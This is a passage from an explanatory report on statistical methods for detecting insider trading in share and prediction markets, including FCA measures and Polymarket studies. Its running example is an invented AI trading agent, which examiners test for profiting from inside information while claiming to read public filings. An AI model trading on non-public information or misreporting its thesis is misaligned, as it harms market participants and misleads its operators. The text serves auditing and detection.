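The result would stay significant at the 5% level unless the ceiling were almost 1.4% per trade or higher. By the estimate in the previous section, a trader who knew in advance whether each company would beat its earnings forecast would make about 2% per trade. The agent's average return is close to that, and the difference is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the agent knew the results.

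The true edge could be much smaller than 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 3.8%, so the edge might exceed the ceiling by as little as 0.7 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the trades are independent, but companies in the same industry often report in the same week and respond to the same developments. Suppose the 140 trades came in batches of ten, and abnormal returns within a batch had a correlation of 0.05. The standard error would rise to about 0.81%, and t would fall to about 2.5. Subtracting the market's return does not solve this problem, because news about one industry can move ten companies' share prices without affecting the market much.

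The examiner should also calculate the standard deviation from the announcement trades, because share prices usually move more when companies report earnings than in a quiet week. If the shares' abnormal returns had a standard deviation of only 4% in quiet periods, using that figure would raise t to 5.9 and make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

One very large gain can also distort the average. A single trade that made 70% would add half a percentage point to the mean of 140 trades. Recalculating the mean without the best few trades would show how much it depends on them. It would not show how many trades are needed to measure a mean reliably, or whether the agent did equally well on its other 200 trades.

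### The UK regulator's three measures

The FCA publishes three annual measures of possible insider trading, based on prices, volumes and the behaviour of individual accounts.

| Measure | What the FCA calculates | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market cleanliness statistic | Share of takeover announcements with an abnormal price rise beforehand | 38% | 41.1% |
| Abnormal trading volume | Share of price-sensitive announcements with unusually high volume beforehand | 6% | 8.1% |
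| Potentially anomalous trading ratio | Share of trading by value before major announcements that came from accounts behaving unusually | 4% | 5.5% |

The text of the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* labels both the 5.5% and the earlier 4.1% as "2024". The 5.5% should be labelled 2025, because the table in the FCA's *OE-M08*, a page of the regulator's outcome measures, gives 4% for 2024 and 5.5% for 2025.

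The 41.1% figure includes price rises that insider trading did not cause. The FCA's threshold would flag about 10% of takeovers even if nothing had leaked. Allowing for this, at least about 35% of takeovers had a price rise that chance does not explain. Some of those rises will have other innocent causes, since analysts and journalists sometimes correctly predict which company will receive a bid, and investors buy on their predictions.

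The figure is also imprecise. Rahimi and colleagues' sample contained 285 takeovers over four years, or about 71 a year. If 2025 had a similar number, the increase from 38% to 41.1% amounts to about two takeovers.

The statistic was 25% in 2022, the last year for which the FCA published a figure using its old method. The old and new methods differ mainly in the prices they use. The old method used closing prices up to the day before the announcement, so it missed any leak on the day itself. This mattered because 35% of takeover announcements in 2023 came during market hours. The new method, introduced in November 2024, uses prices at five-minute intervals over the 48 hours before the announcement and stops five minutes before it. When Rahimi and colleagues applied the old test to five-minute prices for 2020 to 2023, they found 35 additional abnormal movements, 26 of them before announcements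 made during market hours.

The FCA also changed the test to deal with volatile markets. The examiner ranks the share's recent abnormal return against that share's own history, does the same for 500 randomly chosen UK shares, and compares the ranks. Suppose a takeover target has risen more than it did in 93% of its earlier 48-hour periods. In a calm week, few other shares will rank that high, and the FCA will call the movement abnormal. If the whole market is rebounding and 200 of the 500 shares rank higher because of it, the target will be only around the 60th percentile of the comparison, and the FCA will not flag it.

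With the detailed prices, this second change removed 10 movements from the count and added 20. Half of the removed movements were from 2020, during the pandemic. Most of the added ones were in shares whose prices had been so volatile during the estimation window that a later rise did not stand out by comparison. Rahimi and colleagues stress that the higher statistic does not mean UK markets have become less clean.

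An average return across takeovers can hide leaks that a count of suspicious cases would reveal. *Insider trading in the run-up to merger announcements* (Pham and Ausloos, 2020) found no significant average abnormal return before UK mergers from 2015 to 2019, and concluded that the FCA was regulating insider trading efficiently. But it also cites a report that suspicious price movements preceded almost a fifth of takeovers. Both findings can be true if the price rose early in a minority of cases and moved randomly in the rest.

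Someone can trade on a tip without moving the price, especially in a large company's shares, so the FCA also looks at trading volume. *Abnormal Trading Volume Ratio* describes the FCA's method, which divides each trading day into halves and compares volumes in the ten working days before an unexpected announcement with those in the 20 working days before that. The comparison uses Welch's t-test, which tests for a difference between two averages and allows volumes to vary more in one period than in the other. The FCA adjusts the volumes for market volatility, tests shares and derivatives separately, and counts an announcement if either shows an increase that is significant at the 5% level.

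In 2025, the FCA found such increases before 154 of 1,898 announcements (8.1%). Chance alone could produce a rate from about 2.5% to nearly 10%, depending on how the FCA applies the 5% threshold and how many announcements have enough data for both tests. The 154 cases may therefore include few real leaks. The FCA also says the year's volatile markets could have affected the result, despite the adjustment.

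**Accounts that behave unusually.** The third measure is closest to a check on a trading agent. The FCA's *Potentially Anomalous Trading Ratio 2019/20* sets out the test for an account, which must meet all three conditions:

- It does not usually trade the share. The account must have traded at least three times as much in the profitable direction in the ten trading days before the announcement as in the previous 30.
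- It traded mainly in the right direction, with at least three times as much volume on the profitable side as on the other.
- It made a significant profit by five trading days after the announcement, with a minimum of £5,000 for an individual and £50,000 for a company or other legal entity.

The FCA applies this test only when the announcement moved the price by at least 3%, after adjusting for the market's movement, and the move was large for that share. It divides the value of the flagged trading by the value of all trading in the ten days before these announcements. About 0.5% of UK trading fell in these periods, and 5.5% of that looked anomalous, which is roughly 0.03% of all UK trading.

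Comparing an account with its own history screens out many traders with an ordinary reason to trade the share, such as a fund that hedges the same position every week. But the profit thresholds could let an agent like the invented one through. At an average return of 2.5%, a firm's agent would need a £2 million position to reach the £50,000 threshold on one announcement. If it put £100,000 into each of 140 announcements, it would make £350,000 in total and might never reach the threshold on any of them. An operator with the whole ledger can add up these profits, whereas the test checks each announcement separately.

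### How much insider trading goes unprosecuted

Prosecutions show only the insider trading that authorities detect and can prove. In *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, Patel and Putniņš (2021) estimated how many cases go unprosecuted. They collected 453 prosecuted US cases from 1996 to 2016, 365 involving mergers and 88 involving earnings announcements.

They used detection-controlled estimation, which fits two equations at once. The first gives the probability that someone traded illegally before an announcement, and the second gives the probability that the authorities detected and prosecuted it. Only the product of the two probabilities can be observed. If prosecutions followed 2.7% of mergers, for example, insider trading might have preceded 2.7% of them, with every case prosecuted, or 27%, with one case in ten prosecuted.

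To separate the two probabilities, Patel and Putniņš used factors that should affect only one of them. For instance, the number of prosecutions over the following year partly reflects how active the authorities were, but an insider could not have known it when deciding whether to trade.

| Announcement | Estimated share with insider trading | 95% interval | Estimated share of cases prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
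| Merger or acquisition | 19.8% | 16.2–22.8% | 13.8% |
| Quarterly earnings | 5.1% | 3.1–8.9% | 14.3% |

They conclude that at least four times as much insider trading occurs as is prosecuted. Their estimated prosecution rates imply about seven times as much. Nobody can check the undetected cases directly, so these figures depend on whether the factors affect only one of the two probabilities. The earnings estimate is weaker because it rests on only 88 prosecutions.

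The estimates count announcements, so they don't give the probability that a particular account traded illegally, but they help show what the invented agent's profits would require. Its 140 trades beat the ceiling by an average of 2 percentage points, or 280 points in total. If the agent had received tips before only one in 20 of those announcements, or seven, those seven trades would have had to beat the ceiling by an average of 40 points, which is very large for an earnings announcement. Illegal information could explain the excess more easily if the agent had regular access to it, so an examiner should look for a continuing source as well as isolated tips.

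### The Information Leakage Score

Contracts in prediction markets need a different calculation, because their prices already represent probabilities and must end at 0 or 1. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes an Information Leakage Score, which is the fraction of a contract's total price move that happened before the news:

Score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

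If a contract opens at 30 cents, reaches 65 cents just before the news and pays out $1, its score is 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or 0.5, meaning half of the move came before the news. A negative score means the price had moved away from the eventual outcome by then.

The score becomes unstable when the opening price is close to the final value, because its denominator is then very small. Nechepurenko therefore requires a total move of at least 5 cents and an opening price between 10 and 90 cents. The score should also stay roughly the same when the examiner chooses a slightly different time for the news.

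This last condition is hard to meet. In *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026), Nechepurenko applied the score to a Polymarket contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. The contract opened at 25 cents on March 18. News sources dated a US special operation inside Iran to April 3, and the contract paid out on April 9.

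| Time used for the news | Price | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute before April 3 began | 33.5 cents | (0.335 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 | +0.113 |
| One hour before the contract paid out | about 0.2 cents | (0.002 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 | −0.331 |

The price had collapsed between the two dates because traders decided that the operation did not count as US forces entering Iran. The operation was later ruled to count under the market's official resolution process. An examiner who used the payout time in place of the time of the news would have measured this dispute over wording instead of any leak.

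The positive score also depends on the choice of starting price. The contract's average price on its first day was 46 cents, far above the first recorded price, and starting from 46 cents would give a score of about −0.23. Nechepurenko also reports that the price did not change in the last 30 minutes or the last two hours before the event, and takes this to rule out a late burst of informed trading. But the event time was set to midnight at the start of April 3, and the news sources agreed on the timing only to within 12 hours, so these windows may have missed the relevant minutes entirely.

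A deadline complicates the score further, because the chance that the event will occur in time falls each day that nothing happens, and the price should fall with it. If 25 cents was a fair opening price for the Iran contract and the daily risk of the event stayed constant, the fair price would have fallen to about 17 cents by April 3. Compared with that, a price of 33.5 cents gives a score of about 0.22, twice the original figure.

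Nechepurenko's *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) introduces a correction of this kind and tests the score on 12,708 contracts about military, corporate and regulatory events. Only 88 produced a score, and only 12 of those scores were robust to small changes in the event time. A second, independent attempt to date 50 events matched the first on the exact date in 57.8% of cases. Of 32 contracts linked to publicly documented suspicions of insider trading, just one produced a valid score, which was only 0.012. The new procedure excluded the whole group of Iran contracts because their wording was too ambiguous.

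Even a reliable score would describe the contract rather than the trader. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* notes that the same early price move could come from one account with classified information or from many people responding to a leak in semi-private channels. For the Iran contract, the available records of individual trades began on April 8, five days after the event, so they could not show who had bought beforehand. An operator checking its own agent has records of the agent's trades, so it can compare the price the agent paid for each contract with the eventual payout and repeat the calculation for every plausible time at which the news became public.

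## Testing win rates against the odds taken

An agent's win rate means little until the examiner compares it with the odds the agent took, because how often an agent should win depends on the prices it pays. An agent that buys prediction-market contracts at a fair price of 95 cents will win 95% of the time and make nothing. If it instead buys at 20 cents and wins 30% of the time, it loses most of its bets but makes a 50% profit.

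Selling insurance against rare events can produce an even more misleading record. Suppose an agent collects $1 a month for promising to pay $100 if the market crashes, and the chance of a crash is 2% a month. The agent loses $1 a month on average, but it has a 36% chance of going 50 months without a crash and recording 50 wins out of 50.

A milder version of this occurs on Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction-market exchange. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) uses 41.6 million Kalshi trades to study makers, the traders who post offers and wait for others to accept them. In markets about a single company or person, makers won on 63.4% of contracts. But they gained an average of 16.34 cents when they won and lost 23.13 cents when they lost, so they needed to win about 58.6% of the time to break even. They made a profit of 1.91 cents per contract and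 did not need to forecast better than anyone else to do so, because buyers of "yes" contracts systematically paid too much.

### The binomial test

If each of n trades independently has a chance p of winning, the probability of at least k wins is

P(k or more wins) = the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j trades win. The invented agent won 98 of its 140 trades before earnings announcements.

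| Assumed chance of winning | Expected wins | Chance of 98 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no edge) | 70 | 1.2 in a million |
| 55% (the ceiling) | 77 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| 60% | 84 | 9 in 1,000 |
| 63% | 88 | 5 in 100 |

An agent whose true win rate was at the ceiling would do this well about once in 5,000 tries. The result stays significant at the 5% level unless the ceiling is about 63% or higher, well above the 56% estimated earlier for a trader who knew in advance whether each company would beat its earnings forecast.

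The test of average returns on the same trades gave a probability of 1 in 550. Multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong because trades that win more often also tend to earn more.

The lenient 55% ceiling allows for an agent that sometimes sells winners early and holds losers, but this habit can raise a win rate well above that. For example, if prices are equally likely to move up or down, an agent that sells each share once it is up 2% or down 6% will win 75% of the time with no edge, and each loss will cancel three gains. The invented agent's average return of 2.5% shows that this habit cannot fully explain its wins, but it could partly explain them. The examiner can check by recording whether each share was ahead of the market at a fixed time after the announcement, regardless of when the agent sold.

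The result also depends on looking at the announcement trades separately. The agent won 202 of all 340 trades, and an agent at the ceiling would win at least that many about 6% of the time. The examiner therefore needs to choose both the split and the ceiling before seeing the results.

### When every bet has its own price

Prediction-market contracts rarely all cost the same, so each bet i needs its own win probability pᵢ, taken from its price. If the prices are fair, the expected number of wins is the sum of the pᵢ, and the variance is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A short program can calculate the exact p-value by adding one bet at a time and updating the probability of each possible number of wins.

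For example, an account might buy 60 contracts at 95 cents and 40 at 20 cents, all on unrelated events, and win 72 of them. The prices imply 57 expected wins from the first group and 8 from the second, or 65 in total. At those odds, the chance of 72 or more wins is 1.7%. An examiner who used the average price of 65 cents for all 100 bets would get 8.5% and might clear the account. Using the average price overstates how much the number of wins would vary by chance, because the outcomes of the 95-cent contracts were nearly certain.

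To allow for an explainable edge, it makes more sense to multiply the odds of winning by a fixed factor than to add 5 percentage points to every probability, which would turn a 95% chance into certainty. A factor of 1.22 raises a 50% chance to 55%, a 95% chance to 95.9% and a 20% chance to 23.4%. With this allowance, the chance of 72 or more wins rises from 1.7% to 6.8%.

The number of wins also ignores how much each win was worth. To test profits, the examiner can calculate

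Profit = the sum of qᵢ × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the number of contracts and yᵢ is 1 if the bet won and 0 if it lost. A computer can then draw random outcomes using the prices as probabilities, and record how often the simulated profit is at least as large as the real one.

These tests assume that the price is the true probability, which can be wrong. Bartlett and O'Hara found that "yes" contracts in single-name markets won less often than their prices implied, at every price level, so an account that only ever sold "yes" contracts would look skilled. If there are enough past contracts, the examiner should replace the price with the rate at which similar contracts at that price paid out.

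### Several bets on one event

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that in the 2024 US presidential election, people who bought Trump contracts made money whether or not they had overpaid. The result also paid them on every related bet. An account that makes ten independent bets at 40 cents has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning all ten, but a 40% chance if the same election result decides them all.

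The examiner should count all the bets on one event as a single result, the account's total profit under each possible outcome, as with several orders before one announcement. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives example prices. On February 21, 2026, a Polymarket contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28 cost 20 cents. The contracts for March 31 and December 31 cost 63 and 75 cents. One of each would have cost $1.58.

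| When the strike happens | Probability implied by prices | Contracts that pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 28 | 20% | 3 | $1.42 |
| In March | 43% | 2 | $0.42 |
| April to December | 12% | 1 | −$0.58 |
| Not in 2026 | 25% | 0 | −$1.58 |

The average profit is zero, as it should be at fair prices. The strike came on February 28, so all three contracts paid. The chance of all three winning was 20%, the price of the earliest contract, rather than the 9% it would have been if the bets were independent. Polymarket had many more contracts on this question, and the strike settled 18 that were still trading a week earlier.

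Different events can also be related. Fan and colleagues had 338 sets of contracts, each set covering one question with different deadlines, but these came from only 45 conflicts or similar storylines. They resampled whole storylines to calculate the uncertainty of their results.

The invented agent's earnings trades have a weaker version of this problem. If wins within each of the batches of ten assumed earlier had a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the number of wins would rise from 5.9 to 7.1. The chance of 98 wins at the ceiling would rise from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 500.

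### The sign-randomization test

Gómez-Cram and colleagues used another method in a 2026 working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy*, to separate skill from luck on Polymarket. They asked how much each account would have made if it had chosen its side of every event at random.

*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* describes how the researchers kept the events, markets, prices, sizes and times of each account's trades, and changed only whether the account bought or sold. They flipped all of an account's trades on an event together, so an account that bought "Trump wins" and sold "Harris wins" had either both trades reversed or neither. They repeated this 10,000 times and classed an account as skilled if its real profit had a p-value below 0.05 in the simulated distribution.

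Suppose an account made $300 on one event and $200 on another, and lost $100 on a third, for a total of $400. Flipping an event turns its profit into an equal loss, or its loss into an equal profit. Two of the eight possible combinations of signs give a total of at least $400, so the p-value is 25%. With four events, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, so an account must trade at least five events to qualify as skilled.

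The method is attractive because the examiner doesn't need to model how bets on the same event relate to each other. But its null hypothesis is that the account chose sides by tossing a coin, not that it took fair odds. The difference is large for accounts that mostly buy favourites or long shots. The table shows two accounts that each bought the same number of contracts on 20 separate events.

| Price paid | Wins | p-value from flipping signs | p-value from the prices |
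|---|---|---|---|
| 95 cents | 20 of 20 | about 1 in a million | 36% |
| 5 cents | 4 of 20 | 6.25% | 1.6% |

The first account's record is not unusual, because at fair prices more than a third of such accounts would win all 20 bets. The sign-flipping test would classify all of those winners as skilled. It would not classify the second account as skilled, even though that account won four times as often as its prices implied. An examiner looking for people who buy unlikely outcomes on a tip should therefore also test win rates against prices.

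Gómez-Cram and colleagues classed 54,477 accounts, or 3.14%, as skilled. That this is below the 5% of accounts that would pass by luck if nobody had any skill does not by itself show that the study found nothing, because the two percentages may have different denominators.

The 54,477 accounts classified as skilled are 3.14% of about 1.73 million, which is roughly the number of all accounts in the data. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, however, the researchers restricted their main classification to accounts that had traded in at least ten events. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, describes the minimum as ten trades, a much weaker condition. If luck puts 5% of tested accounts past the threshold, 54,477 is more than luck would produce only if the researchers tested fewer than about 1.09 million accounts. If they tested 500,000, luck would account for 25,000,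 and the skilled share would be 10.9%.

Even the 5% is only a rough guide, because the average trader pays costs and so has a slightly negative edge, which makes passing by luck harder. About 6.4% of accounts had losses too large to attribute to chance.

The out-of-sample result is more informative because it does not depend on the denominator. The researchers classified accounts using some of the events, then repeated the test on events they had randomly held back. Of the accounts that first looked skilled, 44% looked skilled again. If all of them had just been lucky, only about 5% should have. To produce this result, about 41% of those accounts would have to be skilled if the test caught every skilled account, and more if it missed some.

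But a trading habit can persist, just as a skill can. An account that always buys at 95 cents has a good chance of passing the test both times. Holding back events at random doesn't remove this problem. It also doesn't show that a skill will last, because the held-back events come from the same period as the others.

Fan and colleagues applied sign randomization to Polymarket contracts on geopolitical events, and separated the profit from predicting that an event would happen from the profit from predicting when. Suppose someone bought the February 28 Iran contract at 20 cents, when the December 31 contract cost 75 cents. These prices imply a 75% chance of a strike during the year and, if there was one, about a 27% chance (0.20 ÷ 0.75) that it would come by February 28. Knowing only that a strike would happen would have raised the contract's value from 20 cents to about 27. So about 7 cents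 of the buyer's 80-cent profit came from being right that a strike would happen, and 73 from being right about the date.

| | Profit from whether | Profit from when |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts tested, at least five sets of deadlines | 71,133 | 13,241 |
| Significant at the 5% level | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Estimated to have real skill | 0.0% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Significant, among accounts with at least ten sets | 6.3% | 12.7% |

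The "whether" result is what luck alone would produce. Some accounts did seem skilled at timing, and 22.5% of those selected on the first half of the data were significant again in the second half, compared with 9.0% of the others. But when Fan and colleagues added these accounts' recent purchases to a forecast based on current prices, the forecast got no better at predicting whether an event would happen within three days. The accounts also traded more through standing offers than other accounts, which suggests at least some of their profit came from getting good prices.

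### Screening for bets that won

A test of win rates is fair only if the examiner chooses the bets without using their results. Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, looked for informed trading in more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each combination of a wallet (an account on the blockchain that records Polymarket's trades) and a market on five signals:

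- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
- its size compared with the wallet's other bets
- its profitability
- how shortly before the event the wallet placed it
- how strongly the wallet's trades favoured one side

Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. The pairs won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in what the two call anomalous profit, an average of about $680 per pair.

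Because profitability is one of the five signals, a bet that won is more likely to be flagged than an identical bet that lost. In a simple model, nobody has any information, every bet has a 50% chance of winning, and each of the other four signals appears at random in 20% of bets. The examiner flags any bet with at least three signals. A winning bet already has one, so it needs at least two of the other four, which happens 18.1% of the time. A losing bet needs at least three of the four, which happens 2.7% of the time. About 87% of the flagged bets will therefore be winners, compared with 50% of all bets.

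Mitts and Ofir combined their signals into a score, so how much selecting on profitability raised the win rate depends on the weight it had. A small weight would be enough. If half of all bets won, a screen that flagged winners about 2.3 times as often as losers would produce a 69.9% win rate without any informed traders. The win rate is also hard to interpret without the prices, since bets bought at 70 cents should win 70% of the time.

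Mitts and Ofir report that the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance in a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to show what results would look like without a real pattern. Such a test corrects for the selection only if the shuffling comes before the screen. If researchers shuffled the outcomes of all bets, recalculated the profits and reran the whole screen, the simple model would give an 87% win rate in both the real and the shuffled data, and they would correctly find no effect. If they instead kept the same flagged bets and gave them random outcomes, they would compare 87% with 50% and find an enormous effect.

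Mitts and Ofir's summary does not specify the order, so the test does not settle whether the 69.9% reflects information or selection. The figure of 60 standard deviations is a small clue. If the 210,718 bets were independent, 69.9% would be more than 180 standard deviations above a chance rate of 50%. The lower figure could mean that the shuffled data had a win rate above 50% because the test allowed for some of the selection. It could also mean that the shuffled win rates varied more because many bets depended on the same events.

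The second possibility is realistic. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts said that many cases of informed trading concern elections, where one result decides a huge number of bets. His example was traders who built county-by-county models of the 2024 election. He counted their forecasts as non-public information because the rest of the world did not have them. Trading on such forecasts is informed trading, but it also takes the kind of skill that an honest agent might claim. Mitts described the method as "just a statistical screen".

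Mitts and Ofir think the $143 million total is almost certainly too low, because they looked only at purchases, excluded positions below $500 and could not detect people who kept their bets small. But the total also includes the profits of lucky bettors, whom the profitability signal helps to select, so the true amount could be higher or lower.

### Long-shot bets

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) largely avoids this problem, because its researchers chose bets by price and size. They counted a bet as a long shot if one wallet spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. They found 66,425 such bets in markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026.

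| Markets | Long-shot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Political | 25% |
| Elections only | 23.5% |
| Military and defence only | 51.8% |

These rates are hard to compare because the average price could differ between categories. A 25% win rate would lose money on bets bought at 30 cents but make a large profit on bets bought at 10 cents. The military figure is more striking because, if prices were fair, no mix of these bets could win more than 35% of the time in the long run.

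But the bets are not independent. In June 2025, wallets placed 19 long-shot bets across three markets on whether the United States would strike Iran by a certain day. One strike made all 19 win. Nineteen independent bets with a 35% chance each would all win about once in 460 million times, but when they depend on a single event, the chance is at most 35%. A few surprising strikes that attracted many bets could therefore raise the win rate for the whole category. The researchers note that Trump's victory in 2024 had a similar effect on election bets. Counting each event once would show much more accurately how unusual the 51.8% win rate is.

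The researchers also looked at individual wallets. In markets where a government, military or other institution decides the outcome, 18% of wallets won at least 90% of their long shots, compared with 11% in markets that the public decides, such as elections. They treat the 11% as a baseline, which is sensible because almost nobody can know an election result in advance. However, a wallet that wins its only long-shot bet has a success rate of 100%. Long shots won more often in the institutional markets (27.6% against 23.5%), so more one-bet wallets would have perfect records there even if information were equally spread among the wallets.

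The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's follow-up, *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, also selects wallets by their outcomes. It defines an "Orca" as a wallet that bets on very few topics and wins more than 75% of its long shots. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that the researchers found 556 Orcas, and that 152 of them, which did especially well in military markets, had an average win rate of 97.2%. This is not evidence that the wallets had inside information, because they needed a high win rate to be classified as Orcas. The category may still help investigators decide where to look first, and it includes most of the notorious cases from earlier press reports.

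### Profits from direction and from execution

An account can also make money without predicting outcomes better than the market. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million prediction-market trades. Ordinary retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

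Della Vedova explains this by separating the directional part of a trade's result (whether the trader chose the right side) from execution (whether it got a good price). In simple terms, the profit on one contract is

Profit = (payout − fair price at the time) + (fair price at the time − price paid)

If an agent posts an offer to buy at 48 cents when the fair price is 50, and wins half the time, it makes 2 cents per contract, all from execution. An agent that pays 52 cents and wins 55% of the time gains 5 cents per contract from direction and loses 2 on execution.

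On average, the automated traders entered more than eight days before a contract settled, while casual retail traders entered about three days before. The retail traders often chose the right side after the price had moved towards it. Someone who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses an average of 5 cents per contract. No type of trader in the study beat the accuracy that prices implied, although a few informed accounts could easily go unnoticed in these averages.

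Akey, Grégoire and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 588 million Polymarket trades. Successful traders mostly posted standing offers, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices available. After examining the most successful accounts, they concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' results. They also found that traders' performance persisted modestly from month to month, but warned that sample selection might explain this.

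The choice of fair price can change how much of a profit counts as directional and how much as good execution. Suppose an insider buys at 10 cents, the market price at the time, and the contract pays $1. The whole 90-cent profit is directional if the examiner uses that market price as the fair price. But if the examiner uses the contract's average price over its lifetime, say 60 cents, 50 cents of the profit will look like good execution. Della Vedova similarly found that a common benchmark, the volume-weighted average price, produced a spurious negative correlation between the two skills. The examiner should use the midpoint between the best bid and offer just before the agent placed its order.

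If most of an agent's profit comes from execution, its stated thesis about reading news is probably wrong, but the profit has an innocent explanation. However, even consistently excellent execution could explain only a tiny part of the invented agent's average abnormal return of 2.5%, because Chen and Pu put the cost of trading large US shares at less than 0.02%.

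## Testing whether the edge sits just before the news

A trader who reads filings well should do somewhat better than the market on most trades based on those filings. A trader who receives draft earnings reports has an advantage only in the companies that those reports cover, and only until the companies publish them. The two could make the same total profit, but they would make it on different trades. Timing is therefore more specific evidence than profit. Luck, skill and a tip can all produce a large gain, but few causes would produce a gain that appears just before announcements and is missing for the rest of the year.

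### Trades before announcements and other trades

The simplest comparison uses the agent's other trades as the benchmark. The invented agent won 98 of its 140 trades before earnings announcements (70%) and 104 of its 200 other trades (52%). The null hypothesis is that its true win rate was the same in both groups. The best estimate of that common rate is 202 wins out of 340, or 59.4%, so the test statistic is

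z = (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ √[0.594 × 0.406 × (1/140 + 1/200)] ≈ 3.3

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in favour of the announcement trades about once in 2,300 times. If wins in the same batch of earnings trades are correlated, as assumed earlier, z falls to about 3.0 and the probability rises to about 1 in 650.

This test doesn't require a ceiling, because any general skill raises both win rates, so it is useful if the agent's operator disputes the examiner's ceiling. But the null hypothesis is a little unfair to an honest agent, whose reading of filings may well be more useful around earnings. If the examiner allows for an honest advantage of 5 percentage points, the odds of a gap this large become about 1 in 150. The gap stays significant at the 5% level unless the honest advantage could be more than about 9 points.

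The comparison should use win rates or volatility-adjusted returns, because share prices move more when companies report. Suppose an agent wins 55% of its trades all year, and the typical move is 6% around earnings reports and 2% at other times. It will make an average of 0.6% on earnings trades and 0.2% on the others, even though its skill is the same.

An honest earnings specialist can produce the same pattern as an agent with a tip. It may put all its research into quarterly results and make its other trades to hedge, invest spare cash or pay clients who withdraw money. Some lawful data, such as estimates of card spending, are mainly useful for predicting the next quarter's sales. Even an agent that researches every trade equally may do best around earnings, because that is when its correct forecasts make money. The examiner should therefore compare trades that share a thesis. The invented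 agent gave the same thesis for both groups. This rules out the explanation that its other trades served a different purpose, but not the explanation that its correct forecasts made money around earnings.

Goel, Hansen and Kanniainen (2024), in *Topological Clustering of Agents in Information Contagions*, turned this comparison into a screening method. They studied 1,586 investors with links to Finnish company insiders, who made 293,750 transactions on the Helsinki Stock Exchange from 2005 to 2009. For each investor and company, they calculated two numbers:

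- how many profitable trades the investor made in the four days before unscheduled announcements
- the average return on trades in those periods, minus the average return on the investor's other trades

The first measure alone would flag anyone who trades constantly. The method sorts investors into overlapping ranges on each measure and groups those with similar trading histories within each range. It then discards any group that shares members with a group in another range, which removes borderline cases. It flags only investors who remain in the suspicious range on both measures.

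The method flagged 256 investors, or 16%. On average, they made about €12,000 before announcements and €95 at other times, while the rest lost about €2,500 before announcements and made about €3,100 at other times. The flagged investors' higher profits before announcements don't confirm that they had inside information, because the method selected them for that pattern.

The flagged investors' social connections are a better check, because the method did not use them. In the 24 most heavily traded companies, every flagged investor had some chain of links to the company's insiders, compared with 78% of the other cases. Goel and colleagues consider this a strong result, but some of the chains were long. When only chains of up to four links were counted, the figures were 78% for flagged investors and 75% for the other cases. Across all 119 companies, they were 71.4% and 70.6%. Nobody knows which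 investors traded on tips, so we can't tell from the study how many of the 256 were innocent.

### Real dates and random dates

Another test keeps the agent's trades fixed and replaces each company's announcement dates with random trading days from the same quarters. The examiner counts how many trades fall just before these dates, and repeats this with new random dates 10,000 times to see how often a random calendar matches the trades as closely as the real one does.

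Suppose the examiner counts trades in the five trading days before each quarterly report. These windows cover about 20 of the year's 252 trading days, so if the report dates were random, about 27 of the invented agent's 340 trades would fall in them. With the real dates, 140 do, which chance cannot explain. But companies usually publish their reporting dates in advance, so this shows only that the agent trades on earnings.

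The win rate in the random windows is of limited use because each random calendar has only 27 trades. It would vary by 9 or 10 percentage points through luck alone, so the agent's 70% would not stand out from an average of 59%. The earlier comparison has much more statistical power because it uses all 340 trades.

Random dates are most informative when the news is unscheduled, as it was in the Finnish study. For example, an agent might buy shares in 60 companies in a year when about 3% of such companies receive takeover bids. The chance of a bid in the five trading days after any one purchase is about 0.06%. The odds against three of the 60 companies receiving bids that quickly by chance would be about 135,000 to 1. The examiner would still have to check for earlier newspaper reports of takeover talks, which random dates don't account for.

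### Actual entries and delayed entries

The examiner can also recalculate the agent's profits as if it had made each trade later. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) did this for trading agents built on 21 language models. The agents managed simulated portfolios in US shares and on Polymarket at live prices for 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. The paper then calculated what each agent would have earned by holding the positions it had chosen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days before. If the agents were guessing, old decisions should do as well as new ones.

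On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2% as the delay grew. Returns on shares barely changed, and a two-day delay improved them by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents were not guessing at random. The evidence is weak, especially for shares. A difference of 2% on Polymarket is small when the agents lost an average of 22% there. The published formula also drops days from both ends of the test as the delay grows, leaving only 18 of the 50 days for the longest delay. An examiner should calculate the actual and delayed returns over the same days.

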